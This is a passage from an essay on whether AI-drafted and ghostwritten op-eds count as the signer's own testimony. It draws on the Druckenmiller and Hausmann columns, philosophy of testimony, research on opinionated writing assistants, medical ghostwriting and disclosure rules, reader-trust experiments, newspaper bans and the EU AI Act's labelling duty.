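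### Ghostwritten op-eds: excuse or indictment

The second premise is historically accurate. Peck notes that plenty of billionaires already pay people to write their op-eds and social media posts. The Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, whom Nover quotes, recalled that many prominent people had published op-eds that "were entirely written by some underling" without much controversy. He thought the only lasting question would be whether the writing was any good.

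Kennedy, in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Newspapers conceived the op-ed page for outside voices, but a staff member or consultant often writes the column. The ghostwriter talks to the named author, who approves the result. Kennedy thinks this was always a deception and that AI has only made it more visible. He would require newspapers to disclose when a ghostwriter or an AI model wrote a chief executive's column, and he expects that readers would then think less of its argument.

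Richard Tofel, whose newsletter Kennedy quotes, takes a position between the two. He thinks readers roughly understand that presidents and chief executives don't write their own op-eds, so there is less need to tell them, even when the writer was a model. But he says editors should know "who or what has done the writing" and make sure that the signer stands behind every word. The *Journal* didn't know about the AI until it learned of it from the press.

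If AI drafting and ghostwriting are alike, they deserve the same treatment, but that treatment need not be lenient. The academics who signed Wyeth's ghostwritten articles could also have said that they were following common practice. Whether ghostwriting is excusable depends on what readers know and what they want. A president's op-ed is excusable for much the same reason as a president's speech. Readers of a professor's op-ed on vaccine schedules, however, assume that the professor has read the studies. If nobody has, a long tradition of ghostwriting only means that others misled readers before. Druckenmiller's column is much closer to the president's op-ed than to the professor's.

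Speeches are a little easier to excuse than columns. Kennedy observes that a speaker at least has to deliver the words and will probably engage with them more than with an op-ed that few people read. He also notes that when Joe Biden ran for president in the 1988 race, nobody minded that he used his paid speechwriters' words, but borrowing from the British politician Neil Kinnock drove him out of the contest. The public apparently objected to taking words from someone who had not agreed to supply them, an objection that does not apply to using a chatbot.

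### The thought behind the text

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by a writer who posts as TsviBT, makes the most thorough argument against Gigot's position, a year before his column. It starts from a natural objection, that if two people think differently but publish identical texts, the difference in their thinking can't matter to a reader who sees only the text. In probability terms, the text would "screen off" the thought, meaning that once you had the text, knowing about the thought would tell you nothing more.

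TsviBT replies that the thought behind a text still matters once we have the text, because how people should interpret and respond to words depends on the process that produced them. A commenter on the essay compared a very long number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an unproved claim about sequences of whole numbers, with a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-hand accounts of abuses. If a model turned out to have produced both, the number would be worth as much as before, since anyone can check it, but the accounts would be worth nothing.

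Readers can check only part of most expert commentary. In a column on the deficit, they can perhaps check the sum, but not the writer's judgement that investors are losing patience.

TsviBT's main claim is that someone who asserts something implies that they believe it for good reason and will explain what they meant if asked. They also stake some reputation on it. Listeners keep a rough record of who was right about what, trusting one friend on mathematics and another on people. The record works only if speakers cannot disown their statements afterwards, for instance by saying that a chatbot wrote the sentence. Listeners may also need to cross-examine a claim, so someone has to be able to answer.

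The essay puts a three-way challenge to anyone about to post AI text:

- If the text contains something surprising and you haven't investigated it, you don't know it well enough to post it.
- If it contains something surprising and you have investigated it, you could write something better yourself.
- If it contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it.

The first branch is the strongest, and is close to Hardwig's point that a layperson relies on the expert to have made the necessary inquiry. The second assumes that everyone who can investigate can also write, but many good scientists write badly, and those who write well may have better uses for their time. The third overlooks who is speaking. If Spiers is right, Druckenmiller's column contained no surprising argument, and the news was that he had signed it.

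TsviBT grants that people can make AI text their own by working on it: "The more you change it, the less my objection applies, quantitatively." But the essay also contains a better standard than the amount of change. TsviBT writes that thinking about a text cannot improve it if you were going to leave it the same no matter what, but can if you would have changed it on finding a fault. By that standard, an expert who checks a sound draft and alters nothing has done as much as one who checks a bad draft and rewrites half of it. A signature's likelihood ratio also depends on whether the signer would have changed the text on finding a fault.

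Other parts of the argument have held up less well. TsviBT wrote that, as of 2025, a model's text had no mind behind it that investigates and corrects itself. Commenters replied that models already looked things up and fixed their own errors during long tasks, and this objection has become stronger since. TsviBT also argued that even if models do have minds, what a model writes is not *your* testimony. Whether that narrower claim is right depends on what a signature adds, not on what models can do.

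### Signing as giving one's word

Philosophers disagree about why a person's word is a reason to believe something. On the evidential view, people mostly say things because they believe them and mostly believe things because they are true, so a statement is evidence for what it says, and a likelihood ratio can express the strength of that evidence. Richard Moran defended an alternative, the assurance view, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). On this view, someone who tells you something gives their word and so takes responsibility for its truth, and that act gives you a reason to believe it.

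Moran built on an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X gives Mr X a reason for suspicion, whether or not the person who shows it to him meant it to. A drawing of the same scene gives him a reason only if he takes that person to be telling him that it happened. On this analysis, a chatbot's column is more like the photograph, because it may be reliable but nobody vouches for it. A signature makes it something like the drawing, because the signer offers it as true, and it hardly matters who drafted it.

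So the assurance view supports Gigot and Druckenmiller on one point. A person can vouch for a statement without having chosen its words, and someone who reads and signs a statement another person drafted has told readers what it says. Fast Company Middle East makes the same point about journalism, arguing that a byline means "I stand by all these words" and has never meant "I wrote all these words", given how much editors contribute.

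A signed column can be the signer's testimony in the full sense without giving readers good reason to believe it. Moran accepted that an assurance gives a good reason only if the speaker is competent and trustworthy. Jennifer Lackey went further in *Learning from Words* (2008), using the case of an eavesdropper, who has received no assurance from anyone yet seems to have as good a reason to believe a remark as the person it was meant for. If so, the reason to believe the remark comes from the speaker's reliability rather than the assurance. This objection is strong, but it concerns why readers should believe a statement and leaves open what makes it the speaker's.

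Spokespeople are a useful comparison because they make statements for others. In *Proxy Agency in Collective Action* (2014), Kirk Ludwig argued that a spokesperson's announcement counts as the organisation's own because the organisation has given that person the role. In *Group Assertion* (2018), Lackey argued that a spokesperson needs authority over the subject and may have some freedom in what to say.

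A president authorizes a press secretary to speak before hearing the words, so if the secretary goes too far, the president can say that the secretary misspoke. Someone who reads an AI-drafted column before signing it has approved the words and has no such excuse. Signing a text one has read is therefore a firmer commitment than sending someone to speak, while signing one unread is like sending out a spokesperson with no instructions.

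Recent philosophical work on AI mostly asks whether a chatbot can assert anything itself. In *AI Assertion* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system can do so only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think some models trained for accuracy may meet the first condition but still fail the second, though people can use such systems to produce their own assertions. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne are more generous in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), calling chatbot statements "proto-assertions", a category they base on how children learn to assert. On either view, a chatbot-written column that nobody adopts falls short of full assertion, but a person who adopts it can make it a full assertion.

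A similar question arises in American First Amendment law. Some scholars argue that AI output is nobody's speech, and so is unprotected, at least until a person does something with it. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, lists ways a person might make it their own: creating, selecting, editing and adopting, which means knowingly putting words forward as one's own. Branum describes a campaign volunteer who tells an automated agent to promote a candidate and leaves it running for weeks. Each post has a human purpose behind it, but nobody has adopted any particular post. Branum argues that no tool can detect adoption, because a detector examines wording and an identity check shows only that a real person is present.

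A byline on an op-ed shows that the signer has adopted the text, which makes the op-ed a much easier case than an anonymous post. Adoption can be enough for the law, which has to decide only whether the words are someone's speech, but readers want to know whether the signer had grounds for the claims.

### Opinions that change during the writing

Gigot said the ideas were Druckenmiller's, and Druckenmiller said the column was his message. Both treat an opinion as something a writer has before starting to write, but two studies suggest that the writing can change it.

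In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers set the assistant to favour social media for some participants and oppose it for others. Afterwards, all participants answered a survey on their own attitudes, and 500 judges rated the opinions in the posts. Participants who had the assistant leaned towards the view it was set to favour, in both their posts and their survey answers.

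Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants on contested public questions, including the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice its bias or its influence on them. The shift was larger than when people read similar suggestions as a fixed text, so writing with the assistant added to the effect of the arguments. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the shift.

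These results weaken a signer's statement that "this is what I think" as evidence that a column is their own, because the signer may be sincere and the view may still be partly the model's. On the assurance view that changes nothing, because the signer still gives their word. But it matters for Gigot's test, which requires the author to have made the argument, and for anyone counting experts, since several economists may sincerely hold an opinion that came partly from the same model.

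The experiments do not show that this happened to Druckenmiller. The researchers chose deliberately slanted assistants, while an ordinary chatbot asked to attack the buybacks would mostly have pushed a writer further in the direction they had chosen. The participants were members of the public, many of whom had probably never thought hard about the question, and the researchers measured their attitudes only shortly after they wrote. An investor with decades in the bond market should be harder to sway on whether governments can control bond prices. But he could still pick up new reasons for his old conclusion, or become surer of it, and later remember the reasons as his own.

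People also get opinions from editors, colleagues and books, and we still consider those opinions their own. Gigot mentions the *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle, who uses AI as a sounding board, much as one might use a colleague. In the experiments, however, most people did not know they had been influenced. Someone who knows that an argument came from a colleague can ask for the colleague's reasons and allow for the colleague's politics.

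### Hard cases

Ricardo Hausmann's *Financial Times* column is the reverse of Druckenmiller's in several ways. Hausmann, a Harvard economist and former Venezuelan minister, argued that tariffs had not reduced America's current account deficit, which was about $1.18 trillion in 2025, almost the same as a year earlier. He explained that part of America's economic strength is the income its companies earn abroad from American knowledge, brands and patents. A tariff on patented drugs could therefore amount to a tax on American companies' own earnings, according to *哈佛教授反關稅評論 疑AI代筆被批垃圾文* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. A detector classified 71% of the column's 841 words as AI-generated.

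Readers reacted badly. In Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor's Anti-Trump Article*, one commenter says that the author "should have just shared the prompt". But if the newspaper's note is accurate, the prompt was a longer draft that Hausmann wrote himself and used the model to cut. Sharing it would have given readers more of his thinking, but also more to read. The commenter's request makes sense when a chatbot has expanded a few lines into a column.

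On the evidence so far, Hausmann's column is more plausibly his own testimony than Druckenmiller's is, because Hausmann's draft existed before the model condensed it. The *Financial Times* was still entitled to enforce its ban on AI in writing, which the *Journal* does not impose on contributors. Condensing can also remove qualifications, so Hausmann would have had to compare the two versions to know whether his argument had lost any.

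Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire*, treats the difference in reception as a double standard. Part of it probably is, but the audiences also wanted different things. Investors wanted to know what Druckenmiller thought, and he could tell them in any prose. Hausmann was explaining a theory, and awkward wording can keep readers from following an explanation. Michael Socolow, a media historian at the University of Maine, gave another reason. Professors tell students to write creatively and in their own style, and Hausmann, a famous professor, seemingly had not. This objection is about the example he set, and it would apply even if every sentence were true and the ideas were entirely his.

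Writers working in a second language pose a problem for TsviBT's view. A Chilean hydrologist might write 700 careful words in Spanish about a dam, have a model translate them into English, and submit the result to an American newspaper. Every claim would be the hydrologist's, though the model chose the English words. TsviBT says that clumsy text from someone struggling to express a true idea is still worth having. That may be true on a forum, but few newspaper editors would print such text, and the hydrologist couldn't easily "write something much better" in English. The column seems no less the hydrologist's testimony than it would be if a human had translated it.

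The danger is in small changes of wording. Abdulhai and colleagues found that a model told only to correct a student's grammar also dropped the word "perhaps", and someone less sure of English is less likely to notice the loss. Keeping the Spanish draft solves most of this, because a bilingual colleague can compare the two versions before publication and a sceptical reader can do so afterwards. A draft settled a similar doubt in the comments on TsviBT's essay, where one commenter worried about first-person statements, including one about a childhood spent online, in a post that its author had worked on with Claude. The author then published the draft from before the model's involvement, and it contained both passages the commenter had singled out, word for word.

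An expert who has a model write a column from a one-line request and then verifies every sentence has a strong answer to TsviBT's first challenge. Suppose an epidemiologist checks the column's 20 claims against the studies, corrects three and signs it. Under the assurance view, the column is the epidemiologist's testimony, and the checking makes it good testimony on each of the 20 points. But checking each sentence does not reveal what the model left out. A column can contain 20 true statements about a vaccine and omit the trial that found no benefit. To vouch for the conclusion, the epidemiologist has to consider whether the evidence as a whole, including studies the draft never mentions, supports it. An expert who knows the field well may do this in a few minutes, and might reasonably prefer it to a day of writing.

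The same expert might instead sign the text without reading it. The byline would look identical, and on the assurance view it would still commit the expert, just as people who sign contracts unread are generally bound by them. Readers would think the expert was vouching for each claim, but the expert would have vouched only for whatever the model wrote, and would have to read the text before answering questions about it. The signature would be no evidence for the individual claims, and little evidence of the expert's opinions beyond the topic and side specified in the request.

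## Disclosure: what labels on ghostwritten and AI-drafted text achieve

Unless someone tells them, readers can't know whether the epidemiologist who signed an AI-drafted column checked every claim in it or never read it. Disclosure means telling readers who or what drafted a text and who paid for it. Medical journals have worked on this since 1985, when ICMJE first issued guidance on authorship, and have gradually added more kinds of disclosure.

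### What medicine has asked people to disclose

The simplest measure is an acknowledgment. Many journals let a professional writer stay off the byline if the paper acknowledges the help, according to *What should be done to tackle ghostwriting in the medical literature?* This gives readers the writer's name and often the employer's, but not how much the writer did, which the people who choose the wording may want to understate. The Study 329 paper credited Sally Laden with editorial assistance, a phrase that could describe either correcting punctuation or writing the first draft.

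Contributor statements list who did what on a paper. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, then a deputy editor of *JAMA*, and two colleagues proposed naming contributors and their jobs in place of authors. Many journals now print such a list alongside the byline, and some use CRediT, a standard set of 14 roles that separates writing the original draft from reviewing and editing it. A truthful list would show when a professor had only reviewed the draft. But authors compile the lists themselves, often from memory. Vesna Ilakovac and colleagues had corresponding authors at the *Croatian Medical Journal* fill in two contribution forms, and reported in 2007 that more than two-thirds described their own work differently on the second. The lists also usually cover only people on the byline, so a ghost author does not appear.

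In September 2001 about a dozen journals, including *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, began to refuse studies unless the responsible author signed a statement that they had had access to the data, accepted full responsibility for the conduct of the trial and controlled the decision to publish. According to *Concerned Journals, Editors And ICMJE*, this gave academics control "at least on paper". Readers gained a named person who vouched for the trial, but they still could not see the publication terms in the company's contract.

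Interest forms show who has paid the people on the byline. ICMJE introduced a common form in 2009, and authors now use it to declare any support for the manuscript, including medical writing, and their financial relationships over the previous 36 months. An unnamed writer or statistician does not fill in a form, and journals rarely check what authors declare.

Public payment records let outsiders check some disclosures. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, a 2010 American law, requires drug and device companies to report what they pay doctors, and the government has published the figures in a database called Open Payments since 2014. In 2018 reporters from *The New York Times* and ProPublica used it to show that José Baselga, chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had failed to disclose company payments in dozens of articles. He resigned within days. The same year,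 Cole Wayant and colleagues compared the database with what 344 oncologists had declared in reports of drug trials, and found that about a third had not fully declared money from the trial's sponsor. The database would probably not have exposed the ghostwriting of Wyeth's hormone papers, though, because the money for those went to a company, DesignWrite, rather than to doctors.

The companies and their writers have their own voluntary guidelines, called Good Publication Practice, first published in 2003 and most recently updated in 2022. They call for a written agreement between company and authors, access to the data for authors, and an acknowledgment of the writer and whoever paid. If Wyeth had followed them, readers would have found DesignWrite's name at the end of each review, but they would still not have known about the marketing plan behind the reviews.

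### Matheson's objection

Alastair Matheson, who had 15 years' experience as a medical writer, argued in *How Industry Uses the ICMJE Guidelines to Manipulate Authorship* (2011) that the guidelines had made misattribution easier. At the time, they had only the first three of their present four authorship criteria: contributing to the research, drafting or revising the paper, and approving the final version. Matheson called these three the "triple lock".

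Suppose a company designs a trial, runs it, analyses the data and writes the paper, but leaves final approval to a professor who commented on the design and revised a few paragraphs. The professor meets all three criteria and must go on the byline. The company is not an author because it does not meet the third, final approval. A hired writer who drafted every word would not meet the first, even if they also gave final approval. The company and the writer are named in the acknowledgments, which Matheson compared to the small print in advertising.

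The World Association of Medical Editors did not count a writer as a ghostwriter if the paper mentioned the writer anywhere. A company could therefore acknowledge the writer as a helper, sincerely condemn ghostwriting, and comply with every rule while still dividing the work behind the paper as it had in the 1990s.

Matheson wanted the top of a paper's first page to show how the paper originated. Companies and writers would join the byline whenever they had done an author's work, and the drug the paper supported would appear just below. A company that kept control of the trial data would have to be among the first three authors, because citations show those names. Matheson also suggested a separate form, signed by a company lawyer, recording who planned, wrote and financed the paper. The Center for Health Journalism's *Full Disclosure* (2011) took up the proposal two months later and likened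 the existing rules to an ill-equipped army.

ICMJE changed its criteria in 2013, though not in the way Matheson proposed. It added a fourth criterion, accountability, and a rule against denying colleagues the chance to approve a paper. The rule may help a company statistician but does little for a hired writer. Wager observed that many medical writers do not feel able to answer for a study they did not run, but Matheson thought this let people who could write a scientific paper step back from responsibility for it.

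Matheson has the better argument about what readers can learn. A journal loses nothing by naming the company in the byline, and few readers study the acknowledgments. However, the article relies on experience, company documents and close reading, and does not show how many papers companies misattributed in this way. In *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, Matheson (2016) gave ICMJE more credit for its rules on trial registration and duplicate publication, but objected that it still accepted commercial writing teams and company ownership of trial data.

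AI-drafted papers also list the professor at the top and the chatbot in a note at the end.

### How readers treat a declared interest

Matheson assumed that doctors would read a paper more carefully if they knew where it came from. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested a similar idea in an experiment published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. They sent 503 internists abstracts describing trials of three imaginary drugs, and 269 responded. The trials differed in rigour, and each abstract listed the funder as the drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, or listed no funder.

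The doctors distinguished strong trials from weak ones, but the funder also affected their judgments. When the abstract listed a company as the funder, the odds that they would prescribe the drug were about a third lower than when it listed no funder, and about half what they were when it listed the NIH. They also rated the company's trial as less rigorous, although the methods were identical. The penalty for company funding was about the same for the most rigorous trials as for the weakest.

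Some penalty is reasonable, because an abstract cannot show which trials a company left unpublished or which rival drug it avoided. But if doctors discount a rigorous trial as heavily as a poor one, patients may miss a drug that works. Jeffrey Drazen, the journal's editor at the time, raised a similar objection in an editorial and urged doctors to judge a trial by its design and data. The experiment used short abstracts about invented drugs, so doctors with a full paper and a real patient may behave differently.

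Disclosure can also change how the person disclosing behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in a 2005 study in which participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins. Participants saw the jar briefly and from a distance, and got help from an adviser who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the researchers told the guessers about this conflict of interest.

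The guessers discounted the advice after hearing about the conflict, but by too little, and their guesses were less accurate as a result. The advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues thought that some advisers felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, and that others exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Someone who has admitted using a chatbot might feel similarly excused from checking its output, though nobody seems to have tested this.

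Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found a more hopeful effect. In their 2014 experiments, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest turned it down more often when they knew it would be disclosed. Authors usually have a choice that Cain's advisers lacked, so a disclosure rule may influence them before they publish. A researcher who would have to write "ChatGPT drafted this review from a one-line request" might decide to write the review themselves.

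### Trust in authors who admit using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran the largest set of experiments on AI disclosure, 13 in all, with more than 3,000 participants. People trusted professors, job applicants and investment funds less after learning that they had used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use, and that Schilke and Reimann traced the loss to a feeling that using AI was not quite legitimate. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

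Disclosing AI use lowers readers' opinion of the author more than their opinion of the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted labelled and unlabelled text about equally but thought people who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. It also describes an experiment in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned who had written them. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) collected 990 judgements of authors from 261 people across six kinds of writing. Learning that AI had been used generally lowered readers' view of the author's trustworthiness and competence, most of all in personal messages. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

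Readers who rely on testimony have reason to care about the author's competence and effort, so the penalty isn't simply prejudice, but it is badly aimed. Suppose readers treat everyone who admits to using AI as a guest author. With the probabilities from the earlier example, they would then assign a claim a probability of 0.60 if a careful expert checked the draft and disclosed the AI use, but still about 0.72 if a guest author skimmed it and didn't disclose the AI use.

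Not every experiment finds a penalty for disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that Akpinar and colleagues (2026) showed people research abstracts with different statements about who had written them. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity, and those written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust. Without a statement, readers spent their effort guessing where an abstract came from, and including one ended the guessing and raised trust.

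The wording of labels probably explains part of the disagreement. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when they were true or written by a person. They did so because they took the label to mean that AI had done everything without supervision. Labels that state how much the model did might avoid this.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested that idea with 40 news readers and got mixed results. Each article had no label, a one-line label, or a paragraph-long label. The one-line label for heavy AI use read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The paragraph listed the stages at which AI had helped, said that human editors had reviewed the result, and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each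 article was. They could also spend a token to see its source, and at the end of each session they said whether they would subscribe.

Participants checked sources more with either label, and most with the detailed one. Trust scores and subscriptions fell only with the detailed label, and were about the same with the one-line label as with no label. Even so, about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted one line with details available on request.

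Forty readers is a small sample, and both groups read unlabelled articles in the first session, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the label's apparent effect. The increase in source checking may be a more useful result than the drop in trust. Lower trust is harmful if it makes readers dismiss a sound article, but readers who check the source have another way to find out whether the article is right.

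### Why few writers disclose

In a survey of more than 6,000 people by the journalism project Trusting News, 93.8% wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, according to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026). Writers are less keen to disclose it. Fiona Draxler and colleagues (2024) use the term "AI ghostwriter effect" for their finding that people were less likely to credit an AI helper than a human one, even when they did not feel that the AI's text was really theirs. In a survey of 777 researchers cited in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, some respondents seemed not to disclose their AI use because they thought it was appropriate or believed that everyone now used AI.

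The incentive is easy to write down. Let *d* be the trust a writer loses by admitting to AI use, *e* the trust lost if somebody else exposes it, and *p* the chance of exposure. Silence costs *p* × *e* on average, so a writer who cares only about trust should disclose when

*p* × *e* > *d*, or *p* > *d*/*e*.

Schilke and Reimann found that exposure by a third party did more damage than an admission, so *e* is larger than *d*. If *e* is twice as large, admitting does less damage on average only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If it is five times as large, the threshold falls to 20%.

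Some writers are much more likely to be exposed than others. Strangers ran Jonathan Alpert's *New York Times* essay through a detector, and Santiago Schnell lost a provost's job after student reporters tested years of his writing. A county official who writes a column for a small daily gets far less scrutiny. An accused writer can also say that the model only tidied the grammar. Detectors can't disprove that claim, and it makes exposure less damaging. Some writers lose little by being open. Stanley Druckenmiller fully admitted using AI when a reporter called, and finance commentators praised the column.

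A writer who used no AI has no easy way to prove it and looks just like one who is hiding it, so some suspicion falls on everybody. This differs from the markets that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed separately in 1981. They showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their goods, buyers assume the worst of any seller who stays silent, so nearly all sellers speak up. In experiments on what Maurice Jakesch and colleagues called the "Replicant Effect", people marked down text they suspected of being AI-written only when they believed the surrounding texts were a mix of human and AI writing, as they are on an opinion page in 2026. These results also suggest that the penalty could shrink if AI drafting became universal, though readers would then learn little from a label.

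### Rules at journals and newspapers

Most journals require authors to disclose AI help with writing, though not always with light editing. According to Anwar, a research consultant writing for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Elsevier asks for the tool's name, its purpose and the extent of the author's oversight, while Taylor & Francis asks for the version and the reason for using it. In November 2023 the *Science* journals, which had at first banned AI text, began to accept it if authors disclosed the tool and the full prompt.

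Anwar calls undisclosed AI drafting a new form of ghost authorship and divides AI use into three classes. Correcting grammar would need no disclosure. Generating a section, or a whole draft from notes, would need full disclosure and a person to check the text. Fabricating data would be misconduct. The first two classes are hard to separate, since rewriting a results section to sound more authoritative can pass for a language correction.

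Few authors comply with rules requiring them to disclose AI use. The American Association for Cancer Research ran Pangram on manuscripts submitted to its journals in 2024 and found AI text in 23% of the abstracts. It requires authors to declare AI use, but fewer than a quarter of those whose abstracts contained AI text had done so. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2025) searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI use. Many of those authors will not have used AI, and a search can miss unusual wording, but these factors cannot explain such a low figure. He and Bu also found that AI use had grown about as fast at journals with an AI policy as at journals without one.

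Newspapers mostly prefer bans. After the Druckenmiller column, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which reports on the news business, asked opinion editors at 24 American newspapers about AI-written submissions. None of those who replied would follow *The Wall Street Journal*, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The table combines some of their answers with the rules Albergotti reported.

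| Newspaper | Rule for outside contributors |
|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | No AI in "developing and drafting guest essays" |
| *The Washington Post* | Writers confirm that no AI or "editing software" created or manipulated the piece |
| *Financial Times* | No AI in the writing process |
| *Los Angeles Times* | AI for research and reporting, but no generated text |
| *USA Today* | Basic spelling and grammar checks only |
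| *Chicago Tribune* | Only opinions "crafted and honed by humans" |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | AI allowed if the argument is the author's own |

Read literally, the *Post*'s wording rules out spelling checkers. It is hard to see how contributors could comply, and because honest people break the rule without thinking, editors who suspect something worse can infer little from a violation.

The bans have reduced AI text less than their wording suggests. Of the 50 guest columns that Pangram flagged in Semafor's test, 12 were in the *Times* and 17 in the *Post*, leaving 21 in the *Journal*. Albergotti did not say how many columns each paper had published, so the counts don't show which paper had the highest rate. One of the *Times* pieces was by Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency under President Biden. Neither she nor the *Times* commented on the flag.

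Several editors told Nieman Lab that they could not really enforce their rules. The *Denver Post* screens columns with a detector, but its editor, Megan Schrader, is certain it has still unknowingly published AI-written material. Helen Jung of *The Oregonian* has tried detectors and doesn't find them especially reliable. Like Gigot, Jung pointed out that newspapers already print ghostwritten op-eds, and thought it would be hard to forbid ordinary contributors to polish their prose with AI, but would still refuse a column whose argument or draft came from a model.

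A ban also discourages disclosure, because a contributor who admits to using AI text at a newspaper that forbids it loses the column, while a researcher who admits to it at a journal that allows it loses some trust. The *Journal*'s tolerance did not lead to a label either, and the *Financial Times* added its note to Ricardo Hausmann's column only after readers complained. Labels were also rare on the flagged news articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand.

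### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The European Union requires some of this disclosure by law. Under Article 50(4) of its AI Act, a "deployer", the person or organisation that decides whether and how to use an AI system, must disclose when it uses AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Personal, non-professional activity is exempt. Makers of AI systems must separately put machine-readable marks in the systems' output.

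The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved in July, explain how the Commission interprets the article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the article's meaning. The Commission counts opinions as well as facts as informing the public, and its list of public matters includes politics, health, the environment and economic developments, so nearly every expert op-ed qualifies. Readers must be able to see the label when they start reading, without special tools.

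The duty to label text has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act gave makers of existing AI systems until 2 December to add their machine-readable marks, but did not delay the labelling duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, gives the same August date. The duty covers only texts published from that date, including those drafted earlier. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

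A large exemption from labelling covers text that a person has reviewed or over which an editor has exercised control, provided some person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least fact-checking. Checking the spelling or giving "cursory editorial approval" does not count. The exemption lapses if anyone has AI make substantive changes after the sign-off.

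A guest author who skims and approves an AI draft would therefore fail the test of human review. But the exemption doesn't require the reviewer to be the named author. The table applies the Commission's reading to four cases.

| Case | Who reviewed the substance | Who is responsible | Label needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert checks every claim and posts the text on a personal site | The expert | The expert | Probably not |
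| Expert posts the text there unread | Nobody | The expert | Yes |
| Expert sends it unread to a newspaper, where an editor checks the facts and could reject it | The editor | The newspaper | Probably not |
| Expert sends it unread to a newspaper, where an editor corrects the grammar | Nobody | The newspaper | Yes |

In the third case, readers see an expert's name and no label, though the expert never examined the claims. The editor need not know that AI was involved. The label may be even easier to avoid in journals, because the Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review. Reviewers normally comment on a paper's methods and reasoning and assume that the author has read the studies. A guest author could therefore avoid the label because of a review that relied on the guest having read them.

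Druckenmiller's column appeared on 24 August, three weeks after the duty began. The Act covers people outside the EU if they foresee that their text will circulate there, and the *Journal* has European readers. A lawyer might argue that an investor's op-ed is a personal activity. If that argument failed, the exemption would depend on whether the paper's editors checked the facts and could have rejected the column. Gigot's public defence concerned the author's opinion and standing, neither of which matters under the exemption.

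Most of the old medical ghostwriting cases would have passed the article's disclosure test. If DesignWrite had drafted Wyeth's review papers with a chatbot, company staff would still have checked each draft before an academic and then a journal approved it. The checking was thorough, and Wyeth, which had the most to gain from the conclusions, organized it. The article would not apply at all to papers drafted by human ghostwriters.

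The exemption is still not a bad rule, because it ought to limit the label mainly to text that nobody competent has checked, which is useful for readers to know. But outsiders can't see whether the review took place. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in June promise to keep policies for human review and to make sure somebody holds editorial responsibility. Media companies that sign may rely on their existing procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Those procedures have failed to keep AI text out of newspapers that ban it.

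### Naming the task, the prompt and the funder

Suppose an association of taxi owners paid for the transport economist's column on bus fares, and the economist decides to disclose having expanded it from three lines of notes. The labels in the table are invented.

| Label | What readers learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| "The author used AI to prepare this column." | A model had some part in it | How much it wrote, and whether anyone checked |
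| "AI drafted this column from the author's notes. The author checked the figures." | Who did which job | What the notes contained, and who paid |
| The three lines themselves, printed below the column | What the economist put in at the start | What the economist checked or changed, and who paid |
| "The Taxi Owners' Association paid for this column." | Who has an interest in the conclusion | Who drafted it |

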